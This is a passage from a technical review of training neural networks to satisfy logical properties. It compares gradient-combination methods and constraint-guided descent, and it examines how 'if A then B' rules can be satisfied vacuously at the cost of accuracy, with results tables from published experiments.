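Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat all these methods as versions of one algorithm. It stacks the gradients into a matrix (the Jacobian) and reduces the matrix to a single update. Their own version, UPGrad, replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the gradients, then averages the results. With two conflicting losses, this gives half of PCGrad's update. With three or more losses, PCGrad's update can still raise one of them, whereas UPGrad's cannot if the step is small enough. Storing the matrix requires memory for one gradient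 per loss, but the method can work from the gradients' inner products alone, which are just three numbers for one task loss and one property loss.

The table compares the results for the example. Falls are per unit of learning rate, and a negative fall is a rise.

| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in task loss | Fall in property loss | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss alone | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
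| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ConFIG | (0.35, 0.85) | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| UPGrad | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

These figures assume plain gradient descent. The first step of Adam or AdamW is nearly the same size for every parameter, so it turns each of the last five combined gradients into a multiple of (1, 1), whose inner product with the property gradient is zero. The property loss therefore stops falling. In *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) identify this weakness in ConFIG and add a three-line correction that masks part of the update. In their experiments, the correction restored conflict-free updates and improved on standard ConFIG.

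### Where training stops

In the earlier one-parameter example, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions whenever θ is between the limit of 0.4 and the best fit to the data at 1. No step there lowers both losses, so PCGrad and MGDA return zero. The table shows where θ ends up when the steps are very small.

| Starting θ | PCGrad | MGDA | Fixed λ above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
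| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

PCGrad ends with a violation of 0, 0.3 or 0.6, depending only on where training began. Every point from 0.4 to 1 is on the Pareto front, and neither method has a criterion for choosing among them. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that methods for finding a single solution on the front usually treat all objectives as equally important. UPGrad accepts preferences, but they cannot move θ off points in this range because every projected gradient is zero there.

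Starting from θ = 0, MGDA stays there, because the DL2 gradient is zero below 0.4 and the shortest combination of the gradients is then zero. MGDA therefore stops training as soon as the rule holds on the whole mini-batch, unless the software drops the property from that update. The point θ = 0 is not on the front, since moving to 0.4 would lower the task loss without breaking the rule. Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad reaches the front for smooth convex losses, under some further conditions. This guarantee is stronger, but the front still includes points that violate the rule by up to 0.6.

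MGDA can also leave a violation when the goals do not conflict. In the earlier example with a second parameter ψ that affects only the rule, MGDA stops with a violation of 1.1, as the gradient-ratio rule did. Because the two gradients are perpendicular, PCGrad adds them unchanged and brings ψ down to 0.4.

Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of their sum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect mini-batch noise to make the second outcome unlikely. In the one-parameter example, noise only partly helps. If half the mini-batches give a task gradient of θ − 1 + 0.4 and the other half θ − 1 − 0.4, PCGrad brings θ down from 2 to about 0.6 before the gradients conflict on every mini-batch. With noise of 1.0 instead of 0.4, θ would fall to about 0.4. The result therefore depends on the batch size, as it does with the gradient-ratio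 rule.

CAGrad, by contrast, converges to a stationary point of the average loss when c is below 1. In this example that point is θ = 0.4, the same trade-off that a fixed λ of 1 gives. If the rule needs a λ of 3, CAGrad would leave some violation. The CAGrad paper points out that another main objective could replace the average. A total loss with a larger λ would be an obvious candidate, but the engineer would again have to choose that λ.

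Stopping when the gradients conflict may be acceptable for a rule that expresses a preference, since it avoids giving up training accuracy to satisfy the rule. A safety requirement needs an update that keeps reducing the violation even when this raises the task loss.

### Giving the constraint priority

Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, propose such an update:

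new θ = θ − η × (∇T + 1.5 × max(‖∇T‖, ε) × u).

Here u is a vector of length 1 that points away from the permitted region when the constraints are violated, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards that region. When the constraints hold, u is zero and training follows the task gradient alone. The small number ε keeps the constraint term from vanishing when the task gradient is zero.

This method is close to the gradient-ratio rule with α raised from 0.5 to 1.5, but it protects the property instead of the task. The constraint term is always at least 1.5 times as long as the task gradient, so the task gradient cannot cancel it. If u has the direction of the property gradient (−1, 1), the combined gradient in the example is (−0.06, 1.06). The property loss falls by 1.12 and the task loss rises by 0.06. In general, the task loss rises when the angle between the gradients is more than about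 132 degrees. In the one-parameter example, θ moves to 0.4 from all three starting points, but it oscillates around that value unless the steps shrink.

The method uses the task gradient and a direction for each violated constraint, and the constraints need not be differentiable. Van Baelen and Karsmakers prove that, for a suitable sequence of step sizes, training converges to the permitted region or its boundary. The theorem assumes that u follows the shortest path to the permitted parameters, which is rarely known for a real network. It covers constraints on the training data and does not guarantee that the final point has the lowest task loss the constraints allow.

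To show how a penalty can fail, they use a loss with one parameter w, which must lie between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. Adding the constraint to the loss as a penalty can leave w at about 2.27, outside both ranges, whereas their method ends at permitted values. A larger penalty coefficient would also have helped. At w = 2, the slope of their loss is −6.75 and the slope of the constraint is 2, so any coefficient above about 3.4 makes w = 2 a local minimum.

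They also tested small networks on two prediction problems, with 200 training examples each. One network predicted the next day's lowest and highest temperatures, which had to stay within limits and in the right order. The other predicted a family's expenses, which could not add up to more than its income. The results are averages over four random starts.

| Problem | Training | Mean squared error | Constraints satisfied (%) |
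|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | No constraints | 0.7441 | 74.90 |
| Temperatures | DL2 loss | 0.0129 | 99.52 |
| Temperatures | Constraint-guided | 0.0079 | 99.96 |
| Family expenses | No constraints | 0.0012 | 98.69 |
| Family expenses | DL2 loss | 0.0066 | 95.87 |
| Family expenses | Constraint-guided | 0.0017 | 99.89 |

The constraint-guided networks satisfied the most constraints on both problems. On family expenses, their error was somewhat higher than that of networks trained without constraints. The comparison with DL2 is less informative because Van Baelen and Karsmakers report no search for its coefficient. On family expenses, the DL2 loss lowered both constraint satisfaction and accuracy, which suggests that its coefficient or learning rate was unsuitable. On temperatures, the two errors differ by less than the spread between runs.

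The constraints here were simple inequalities on the training examples, with no "or" and no counterexample search. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test PCGrad, MGDA, CAGrad, ConFIG or Jacobian descent on a loss from a differentiable logic. Most evidence on these methods comes from networks that learn several tasks from labels.

### Evidence from multi-task learning

Kurin and colleagues compared several of these methods with the plain sum of the losses, where every coefficient is 1. They trained with each method, including the plain sum, using standard protection against overfitting, such as early stopping and a penalty on large parameters. The tests covered overlapping digits, 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. None of the methods consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on the face attributes, but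 only 30% slower on the street scenes. With 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

They suggest that the special methods work partly by limiting overfitting. MGDA, and PCGrad when there are two tasks, can stop at more points than gradient descent on the summed loss, including points where that sum could still fall. The same behaviour left θ at 0.7. Stopping short can improve results on new data in multi-task learning, but in property-driven training it can leave the rule broken.

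In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the coefficients instead of fixing them at 1. They trained networks to translate English into two languages, trying nine proportions of the two and six learning rates. PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm reached only points on the front that the weighted sums had already reached. In most runs, the coefficients these methods set hardly changed during training. For French and Romanian, a 30–70 split gave the best test results on both languages, and the three methods missed it because their coefficients stayed nearly equal.

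Computing separate gradients also cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that the extra time was better spent training a network four times as deep on a weighted sum. This network trained at a similar speed and improved both translations.

The two studies disagree about whether equal coefficients are enough. Kurin and colleagues found equal coefficients competitive on street scenes, where one loss was about ten times as large as the other. Xin and colleagues got most of their best trade-offs by giving the larger loss less than a fifth of the total weight. Their finding matters more for logical properties, since the scale of a property loss depends on the logic and even on the units.

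Later work has defended the special methods in two ways. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* argues on theoretical grounds that weighted sums miss some balanced solutions, and its experiments found such solutions with special methods. Its illustration is a linear model in which three tasks share one hidden unit. With only two tasks in that model, the attainable losses trace an ellipse, and weighted sums can reach every point on its Pareto front. The paper's simplest counterexample therefore does not apply to one task and one property, though the question remains open for nonlinear networks.

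The other defence is experimental. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tuned all methods and found that equal coefficients did as well as the special methods when two tasks were similar, but worse when one task was to classify a digit and the other to reconstruct a second digit. On street scenes, the special method they tracked outperformed equal coefficients only after they added a third task, and the gap grew when they raised the number of object classes to 19. They also found that tuned fixed coefficients were competitive with the special methods, but considered a grid search impractical when there are many tasks. *AutoScale* (2025) instead looks for good fixed coefficients within a single training run. With one property there is only one λ to find, so the compute needed for the search is a weaker argument for the special methods.

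These methods do better on physics-informed networks. With two losses, ConFIG and PCGrad beat the plain sum on all four problems that Liu, Chu and Thuerey tested. IMTL-G, which steps in the same direction as ConFIG but by a different length, did worse than the plain sum on one of them, so the length of the update matters as well as its direction. The comparison included several adaptive rules but no tuned fixed coefficient. The losses also share a minimum in principle, as in the earlier physics-informed tests.

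Learning rates make all of these comparisons harder to interpret. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates and found that the choice of those three changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Repeating a run with several seeds, as Van Baelen and Karsmakers did, therefore does not show that a method is better unless the learning rate of each competing method was also tuned thoroughly.

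## Accuracy lost when a rule is satisfied by avoiding its premise

Every method so far, from a fixed λ to combined gradients, uses the property loss to measure whether the network has learned the rule. A low loss can be misleading for rules of the form "if A then B". Such a rule is false only when the premise A is true and the conclusion B is false, so a network can satisfy it by making B true or by making A false.

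A rule might require that when a network predicts that an image is probably a cat, it must give "dog" at least as high a probability as "frog". A network that never predicts "cat" satisfies this rule vacuously, because the premise is never true, but it is wrong about every cat. Vacuous satisfaction is correct for a picture of a truck, and it reduces accuracy only when training extends it to pictures of cats.

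### The gradient of one implication

Reichenbach's version of "if A then B" has the truth value 1 − x + xy, where x is the truth of the premise and y the truth of the conclusion. The property loss is one minus this value, or x(1 − y). Gradient descent on this loss lowers x in proportion to 1 − y and raises y in proportion to x. When y is low and x is not close to 1, lowering the premise reduces the loss faster than raising the conclusion does.

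If the premise x is slightly closer to 0 than the conclusion y is to 1, the difference also grows, because the gradient on y shrinks as x falls. If gradient descent could move x and y freely in very small steps, x² − (1 − y)² would stay constant, which gives the end points in the table.

| Start | Force lowering x | Force raising y | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.9, y = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | x = 0.41, y = 1 |
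| x = 0.6, y = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | x = 0, y = 0.47 |
| x = 0.1, y = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | x = 0, y = 0.11 |

Training satisfies the rule through its conclusion only if x + y starts above 1, and even then the premise can lose more than half its truth value. In the last row, the premise starts with a very low truth value, and nearly all of the gradient goes towards lowering it further. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that most examples may be of this kind.

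Lowering a network's confidence in a rule's premise is often the right correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) discusses the rule that all ravens are black. If a network labels an object as a raven that is not black, the raven label is probably wrong, since the world contains far more non-black things that are not ravens than it does ravens. But the rule also lowers the network's confidence in the raven label when the object really is a raven.

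### Pressure from images that already obey

DL2 distributes the force differently. It turns the cat rule, with "probably" meaning a probability of at least 0.1, into

max(cat − 0.1, 0) × max(frog − dog, 0).

Suppose the network gives cat 0.9, frog 0.05 and dog 0.02. The slope of the DL2 loss is then 0.03 for cat and 0.8 for the gap between frog and dog, so the gradient is about 27 times larger for the rule's conclusion than for its premise. If cat is below 0.1, the loss is zero and DL2 has no effect on training for that image.

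The fuzzy comparison that Flinkow and colleagues used in 2024 gives the premise "cat is at least 0.1" a truth value of 0.67 when the cat score is 0.05, and 0.18 when it is 0.01, although the premise is false in both cases. With Reichenbach's formula, training on an image that already obeys the rule can therefore keep lowering its cat score. Above 0.1 the comparison is flat, so an image that the network confidently calls a cat does not directly lower its own cat score. By these formulas, the reduction comes from training on the other images, which can also lower the scores of cat images because the network uses the same parameters for every image.

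He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, observed this kind of pressure in a small experiment and named it implication bias. Their data formed four clusters, each with its own colour and shape, and all the blue points were circles. They trained a network on shape labels plus a single rule, either "if blue, then circle" or the reverse. The network classified colours correctly at the start, but by the end it classified no points as blue. Most points were neither blue nor circular, and their many small losses outweighed those of the relevant points. In one case the network also misclassified shapes, although it was trained on shape labels.

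### Class similarity on CIFAR-10

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on ten such rules at once, one for each class of CIFAR-10. The rules had to hold when each pixel changed by up to 24/255. All figures are percentages.

| Logic | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.96 | 36.96 | 62.83 |
| DL2 | 78.23 | 61.69 | 65.54 |
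| Gödel | 65.08 | 86.08 | 58.94 |
| Goguen | 97.65 | 79.65 | 52.50 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 99.38 | 21.79 | 13.93 |
| Łukasiewicz | 99.97 | 97.07 | 18.66 |
| Reichenbach | 99.93 | 13.25 | 13.06 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 99.21 | 9.54 | 16.05 |
| Yager | 99.47 | 24.60 | 16.59 |

The five logics with the highest constraint accuracy, all above 99%, produced networks that were almost useless as classifiers. Flinkow and colleagues explain that these networks satisfied the cat rule by keeping the probability of "cat" low even for cats, and did the same for other classes. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 must include at least one of 0.1 or more, so the networks cannot have made all ten premises false. But a network can put nearly all the probability on one class, and then only that class's rule needs a true conclusion. Giving every image the same answer scores 10% on classification, not far below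 these networks.

Neither training on the data alone for the first ten of the 50 passes nor using the sigmoidal version of Reichenbach's formula prevented the collapse. Van Krieken and colleagues designed that version to reduce the imbalance between premise and conclusion, and it performed best in their own experiments.

DL2 was the only logic that raised prediction accuracy. Gödel's formula, which has no slope in x, lowered it by about four points. Its constraint security is also lower than it appears, because the counterexample search must have missed many violations. The search found violations around only 14% of the images, while random sampling found them around 35%.

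### Even and odd digits

The same study's MNIST experiment also produced much vacuous satisfaction, but without the loss of accuracy. Under its rule, if the even digits together have a probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the correct one must together have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The same condition applies with even and odd exchanged. The rule is strange because a network that assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a 4 breaks it unless the other even digits get at least three quarters of the remaining 0.01.

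About half the images show even digits, so each part should be vacuous about half the time.

| Logic | Even part vacuous | Odd part vacuous | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.75 | 55.54 | 91.43 | 29.08 | 25.18 |
| DL2 | 16.97 | 90.52 | 91.50 | 97.80 | 72.39 |
| Gödel | 94.45 | 94.96 | 91.66 | 99.48 | 89.47 |
| Goguen | 70.45 | 59.58 | 91.00 | 61.98 | 48.27 |
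| Kleene-Dienes | 52.34 | 55.10 | 90.41 | 79.41 | 77.59 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 100 | 90.83 | 100.00 | 99.93 |
| Reichenbach | 0 | 100 | 91.10 | 100.00 | 99.94 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 0 | 100 | 90.97 | 100.00 | 99.72 |
| Yager | 0 | 100 | 90.70 | 100.00 | 99.57 |

With the last four logics, the network gives the even digits a combined probability of at least 0.6 on every image, including pictures of odd digits. (Flinkow and colleagues say the odd digits are always above the threshold instead, but their percentages do not support that.) To satisfy the even part of the rule, that combined probability must then be at least 0.75. For a picture of a 7, a network can do this and still rank 7 first by giving 7 a probability of 0.24 and each of the five even digits 0.152.

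Accuracy survives on MNIST because the premise concerns a sum of five probabilities, which can be low while one of the five is the highest of all ten. On CIFAR-10, each premise concerns a single class, and a class with a probability below 0.1 can never be the most probable of ten. Even on MNIST, the correct answer for an odd digit can never have a probability above 0.25, so the probabilities are of little use for judging the network's confidence, a loss that prediction accuracy does not measure.

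Gödel's formula led to a different evasion. Both parts of the rule were vacuous for at least 89% of the images, which is possible only if the even and odd digits each receive between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total probability. The formula cannot lower a premise directly, so the likely cause is that training on the two conclusions pushes the predictions in opposite directions.

### Blocking or shrinking the force on the premise

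The most direct remedy is to stop the rule's loss from changing the premise. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, trained networks to recognise objects in simple grid games. Under one rule, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the next cell is a wall. A network could satisfy this rule by never detecting the agent. To prevent this, they computed the premise as usual but blocked gradients through it, so the rule's loss could change only the conclusion. Recognition was almost perfect over ten random seeds, but poor without this block.

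The drawback is that the rule can no longer correct a false premise. If a network misclassifies a swan as a raven, the raven rule now trains it to label the swan black. The games avoid much of this risk because another rule requires exactly one agent in every image, which helps determine independently whether the premise is true.

He and colleagues instead reduce the influence of examples with small losses by ignoring losses below a cut-off, squaring the losses, or both. Squaring reduces the force on the premise from 0.9 to 0.16 for an irrelevant example with x = 0.1 and y = 0.1, and increases the force on the conclusion from 0.9 to 1.46 for a real violation with x = 0.9 and y = 0.1.

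One test used CIFAR-10 images arranged as sums, with classes standing for digits and a hundred rules for addition. With one labelled image per class, the ordinary fuzzy loss reached 19.0% accuracy, the semantic loss 67.9% and the version with a cut-off 85.8%. The fuzzy loss and the new versions used the same coefficient, λ = 0.7, which may have suited one better than the other and so accounted for part of the gap. On CIFAR-100, with rules linking each class to its group, the gain over training without rules was less than one percentage point. The cut-off also has to be tuned, and on MNIST accuracy dropped when it was as low as 0.001.

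### Learning which part of a rule to satisfy

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, change both the translation of the rule and the way its loss is balanced. They use hinges for comparisons, as DL2 does, but replace its product for "A or B" with

τ₁ × loss of A + τ₂ × loss of B, where τ₁ + τ₂ = 1.

Training adjusts the two τs, which Li and colleagues call dual variables, to minimize this sum. The loss for an "and" has the same form, but training adjusts its τs to maximize the sum. Once the τs settle, the loss for an "or" equals the loss of its least violated part, and the loss for an "and" equals the loss of its most violated part.

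Taking the smaller loss from the start would be simpler, but training could get stuck. For example, suppose the rule is "v² is at most −1, or 3v is at least 2", and v starts at 0. The first part is impossible to satisfy, but training would use its loss because it is 1, while the second part's is 2. The slope of the first part's loss is zero at v = 0, so v would never move. With both τs at 0.5, the second part's loss also contributes and moves v up to 2/3, where the rule holds.

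For a rule "if A then B", the τs divide the training pressure between "not A" and B. The formula doesn't favour B, and the τs drift towards whichever part has the smaller loss. That could be "not A", which satisfies the rule by avoiding its premise, so any preference for B has to come from the data.

The coefficient also changes during training. Li and colleagues treat the violation μ as uncertain, with a spread δ, and penalise the distance between this distribution and a violation of exactly zero. Training minimises

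task loss + log δ + μ²/(2δ²) + log Φ(μ/δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the last term accounts for violations never being negative. After each step, δ² becomes the average violation, but never less than 0.01. The factor on the squared violation, 1/(2δ²), is therefore 1.7 when the average violation is 0.3, about 17 when it is 0.03, and at most 50. This closely resembles uncertainty weighting, including the need for a limit. Exactly minimising the second and third terms would set δ² to the average squared violation instead.

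Li and colleagues describe the result as a game in which the network's parameters minimise the whole sum, while δ minimises only the part that comes from the rule. They aim for an equilibrium where accuracy and rule satisfaction cannot both improve. Their theorem guarantees an approximately stationary point, which may or may not be such an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine how much accuracy the network gives up, since a Pareto front contains many such points.

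### Recognising a 6 without labels

Li and colleagues also devised the task with unlabelled 6s, which tests directly for vacuous satisfaction. Its rule is that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the image itself is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule vacuously by no longer classifying upside-down 6s as 9s. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* later repeated the test. The last two columns of each table give the share of 6s for which each part of the rule holds.

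Results from Li and colleagues:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Upside-down 6 not called 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

Results from the later test:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Upside-down 6 not called 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
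| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

Only the new method learned the 6 in the first test, but it took the shortcut in the second. The second test used 10,000 training examples and five passes, compared with Li and colleagues' 60, so the τs may not have had time to settle on the right part. A method whose formula does not favour the conclusion could well be this sensitive to the setup.

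Two other methods succeeded in the later test: DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars, and the paper's proposed matrix method, which encodes the rules as matrix operations on the network's outputs. When the missing digit was 9 instead of 6, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of the 9s, compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog.

Li and colleagues tested three more tasks, averaging five runs for each. The score is accuracy, except on the shortest-distance task, where it is mean squared error, so lower is better.

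| Task | Score: baseline | Score: DL2 | Score: Li | Satisfied: baseline | Satisfied: DL2 | Satisfied: Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten formulas, 2% labelled | 57.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 57.5 | 82.4 |
| Handwritten formulas, 5% labelled | 75.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 86.6 | 92.8 |
| Shortest distances | 8.90 | 14.21 | 7.09 | 43.9 | 65.3 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 network | 51.0 | 32.6 | 53.4 | 63.0 | 31.2 | 81.1 |
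| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 network | 46.6 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 78.4 | 87.2 |

Li and colleagues' method had the best score and the highest satisfaction in every row, and on CIFAR-100 each pass took at most 8% longer than in ordinary training. These rules are not of the form "if A then B", so the gains must come from the translation and the balancing in general. Li and colleagues give no coefficient for DL2, and its accuracy with the VGG16 network had a standard deviation of almost ten points, so poor tuning may explain part of why it did worse.

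### Choosing λ for a rule with a premise

No choice of λ removes the shortcut from the property loss, because λ scales the gradients on the premise and the conclusion by the same factor. But λ does affect whether the task loss can keep the premise true where it should be.

For a picture of a cat, let x be the predicted probability of "cat", which also serves as the truth value of the premise, and suppose the truth value of the conclusion is fixed at y = 0.2. With cross-entropy and Reichenbach's formula, the total loss is −log x + λ × 0.8x, where λ is the weight on the logic loss. The total is smallest at x = 1/(0.8λ), or at x = 1 if λ is below 1.25.

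| λ | Probability of "cat" | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.95 |

An engineer who chose λ by rule satisfaction alone would pick the largest value, at which a ten-class network can no longer classify the picture as a cat. Using a Lagrange multiplier has the same problem, because the multiplier stops rising once the measured violation is gone, regardless of how the network removed it.

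Combining accuracy and satisfaction into one score helps only if a network whose accuracy has collapsed scores poorly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adding the percentages for prediction accuracy and constraint security gives 115.7 for Łukasiewicz's logic and 99.8 for the baseline, which ranks the collapsed network higher. Multiplying them as fractions, as Flinkow and colleagues did to choose which pass to report, gives 0.18 for Łukasiewicz's logic and 0.23 for the baseline. GradNorm set the coefficients, so the experiment does not show how large λ has to be before accuracy collapses.

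A network can satisfy a rule and still perform badly for reasons other than a false premise. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) describes networks that learn to label individual items from a result computed over several of them. In one task, satisfaction was about 96% in all 20 runs, but roughly half the runs labelled over 90% of the items correctly and the rest labelled almost none correctly. In another task, training collapsed when two auxiliary losses had coefficients of 0.15 and 0.5, but not when both coefficients were zero.

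Studies of "if A then B" rules therefore need to report both how often the premise is false and how often it should be false according to the labels. Flinkow and colleagues give these shares for the even and odd digits but not for CIFAR-10, where only a tenth of the test images are cats and a correct network would satisfy the cat rule vacuously on most of the others. Constraint accuracy on the cats alone, reported with the share of cats that the network still recognises, would be more informative for that rule.

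## How much accuracy reported experiments give up

The collapse on CIFAR-10, where some networks could barely classify images, is an extreme case. In most comparisons with a baseline, training on a property lowers prediction accuracy by 0 to 15 percentage points. Flinkow and colleagues ran many of the experiments that measure both accuracy and satisfaction, and the table draws on their studies from 2024, 2025 and 2026, which all used a counterexample search during training. For images, the region is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy and security are percentages.

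| Year | Data and rule | Region | Logic | Accuracy or error: baseline | With rule | Security: baseline | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MNIST: no output moves by more than 0.1 | 0.4 | DL2 | 99.17 | 92.97 | 0.02 | 80.82 |
| 2024 | MNIST: same rule | 0.4 | Fuzzy | 99.17 | 91.02 | 0.02 | 93.47 |
| 2024 | Fashion-MNIST: same rule | 0.2 | DL2 | 89.79 | 79.22 | 0.02 | 58.14 |
| 2024 | Fashion-MNIST: same rule | 0.2 | Fuzzy | 89.79 | 75.23 | 0.02 | 86.89 |
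| 2024 | Traffic signs: one group gets nearly all the probability | 16/255 | DL2 | 98.66 | 98.27 | 63.61 | 88.61 |
| 2024 | Traffic signs: same rule | 16/255 | Łukasiewicz | 98.66 | 98.05 | 63.61 | 94.21 |
| 2025 | MNIST: no output moves by more than 0.05 | 0.3 | DL2 | 99.30 | 96.96 | 0.49 | 92.38 |
| 2025 | MNIST: same rule | 0.3 | Fuzzy | 99.30 | 86.27 | 0.49 | 92.18 |
| 2025 | Drone: pitch down when far above the path | box | DL2 | error 0.00036 | 0.00066 | 34.38 | 98.44 |
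| 2025 | Drone: intermediate output near the path | box | DL2 | error 0.00036 | 0.00104 | 0 | 95.31 |
| 2025 | Drone: pitch up when diving towards the path | box | DL2 | error 0.00036 | 0.00123 | 0 | 95.31 |
| 2025 | Drone: output changes slowly near the path | box | Fuzzy | error 0.00036 | 0.00217 | 0 | 93.75 |
| 2026 | MNIST: correct class scores highest | 0.2 | QLL | 97.6 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 67.8 |
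| 2026 | Fashion-MNIST: correct class scores above a threshold | 0.2 | QLL | 87.4 | 86.7 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| 2026 | Fashion-MNIST: clothing kept apart from footwear | 0.1 | QLL | 87.4 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 99.0 |
| 2026 | Dice: never two opposite faces | 4/255 | QLL | 83.8 | 82.9 | 56.5 | 95.3 |

The drone in Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 experiments is a glider modelled on a winged seed, and it steers by shifting its centre of mass. A small network takes six inputs, such as speed and pitch, and outputs a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193. The baseline's error was 3% of that range, and training on a rule raised it to between 5.5% and 18%.

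In the 2026 rows, which are averages over five random seeds, accuracy never fell by more than 2.2 points. The gradient-ratio rule is probably one reason, since it protects accuracy at the property's expense. Flinkow and colleagues also trained the dice network on a stricter property, which requires it to name exactly one face from each opposite pair. Accuracy was 82.5%, almost the same as with the milder property, but security reached only 49.7%.

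The closest match between the 2024 and 2026 studies is DL2 on Fashion-MNIST with a region of 0.2. Security was similar, at 58.14% in 2024 and 62.1% in 2026, but accuracy fell by 10.6 points in 2024 and by only 2.4 in 2026. Both the balancing method and the rule changed between the studies. The 2024 study used GradNorm and a rule that limits how far any output may move, while the 2026 study used the gradient ratio and a rule that only requires the correct class to keep the highest score. The two experiments can't show which change mattered more.

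### Larger regions

The traffic-sign rule reduced accuracy far more in an early experiment with a much larger region. *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning*, a poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, reports that with a radius of 0.6, accuracy fell from 56.73% to between 28.00% and 34.76%, depending on the logic. With the later radius of 16/255 (about 0.06), no logic reduced accuracy by more than 0.61 points. But the two baseline accuracies differ by 42 points, so something other than the radius also changed, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the region.

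If pixel values run from 0 to 1, geometry gives a reason to expect a large loss of accuracy at a radius of 0.6. Where the rule holds, a group's total probability is either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, and it cannot switch between the two within a region because a network's outputs change continuously with its input. The same group is therefore the most probable everywhere in the region. With a radius of 0.5 or more, the region around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from middle grey. A network that fully satisfied the rule would have to assign every image to the group that is most probable for the grey picture, so its accuracy could be no higher than that group's share of the images.

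At smaller radii, the conflict arises only between images that are close together. If two images belong to different groups and no pixel differs by more than twice the radius, their regions overlap, so the network can't satisfy the rule around both while classifying both correctly.

A large region does not necessarily lower accuracy if the trained network still often violates the rule. The poster also describes a robustness rule on traffic signs, with a radius of 0.4 and a limit of 0.01 on any change in output. Accuracy changed little, from 94.68% to 94.32% with DL2 and 95.50% with fuzzy logic. Satisfaction of the rule rose from 28.45% to only 56.46% with DL2 and 68.76% with fuzzy logic.

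### Rules that disagree with the data

In the drone experiments, how often the baseline network obeys each rule gives a rough measure of how far that rule disagrees with what the network learns from data alone. At random points far above the path, the baseline obeyed the first rule 96.88% of the time, and enforcing it with DL2 raised the error 1.8-fold. The baseline obeyed the second rule at 23.44% of random points and the third at none, and the error rose 2.9-fold and 3.4-fold, respectively. The rule about slow changes did not fit this pattern, since the baseline obeyed it at 57.81% of points but enforcing it produced the largest errors. This rule limits the slope of the output across a wide box, so the network can no longer react sharply to small changes in the readings when it needs to.

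Some of this disagreement may come from the boxes. Whether a drone is "far above the path" depends on its horizontal and vertical positions together, but a box needs fixed limits for each reading. The published definitions set the height limit using the horizontal position in the training example, but let the horizontal position vary within the box. For a training example 30 metres along a path that descends one metre for every metre forward, the box includes a drone 5 metres along at a height of −20 metres, which is 15 metres below the path. Read literally, the rule requires that drone to pitch down as well. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that boxes cannot represent such regions exactly, but they do not measure the effect on the error.

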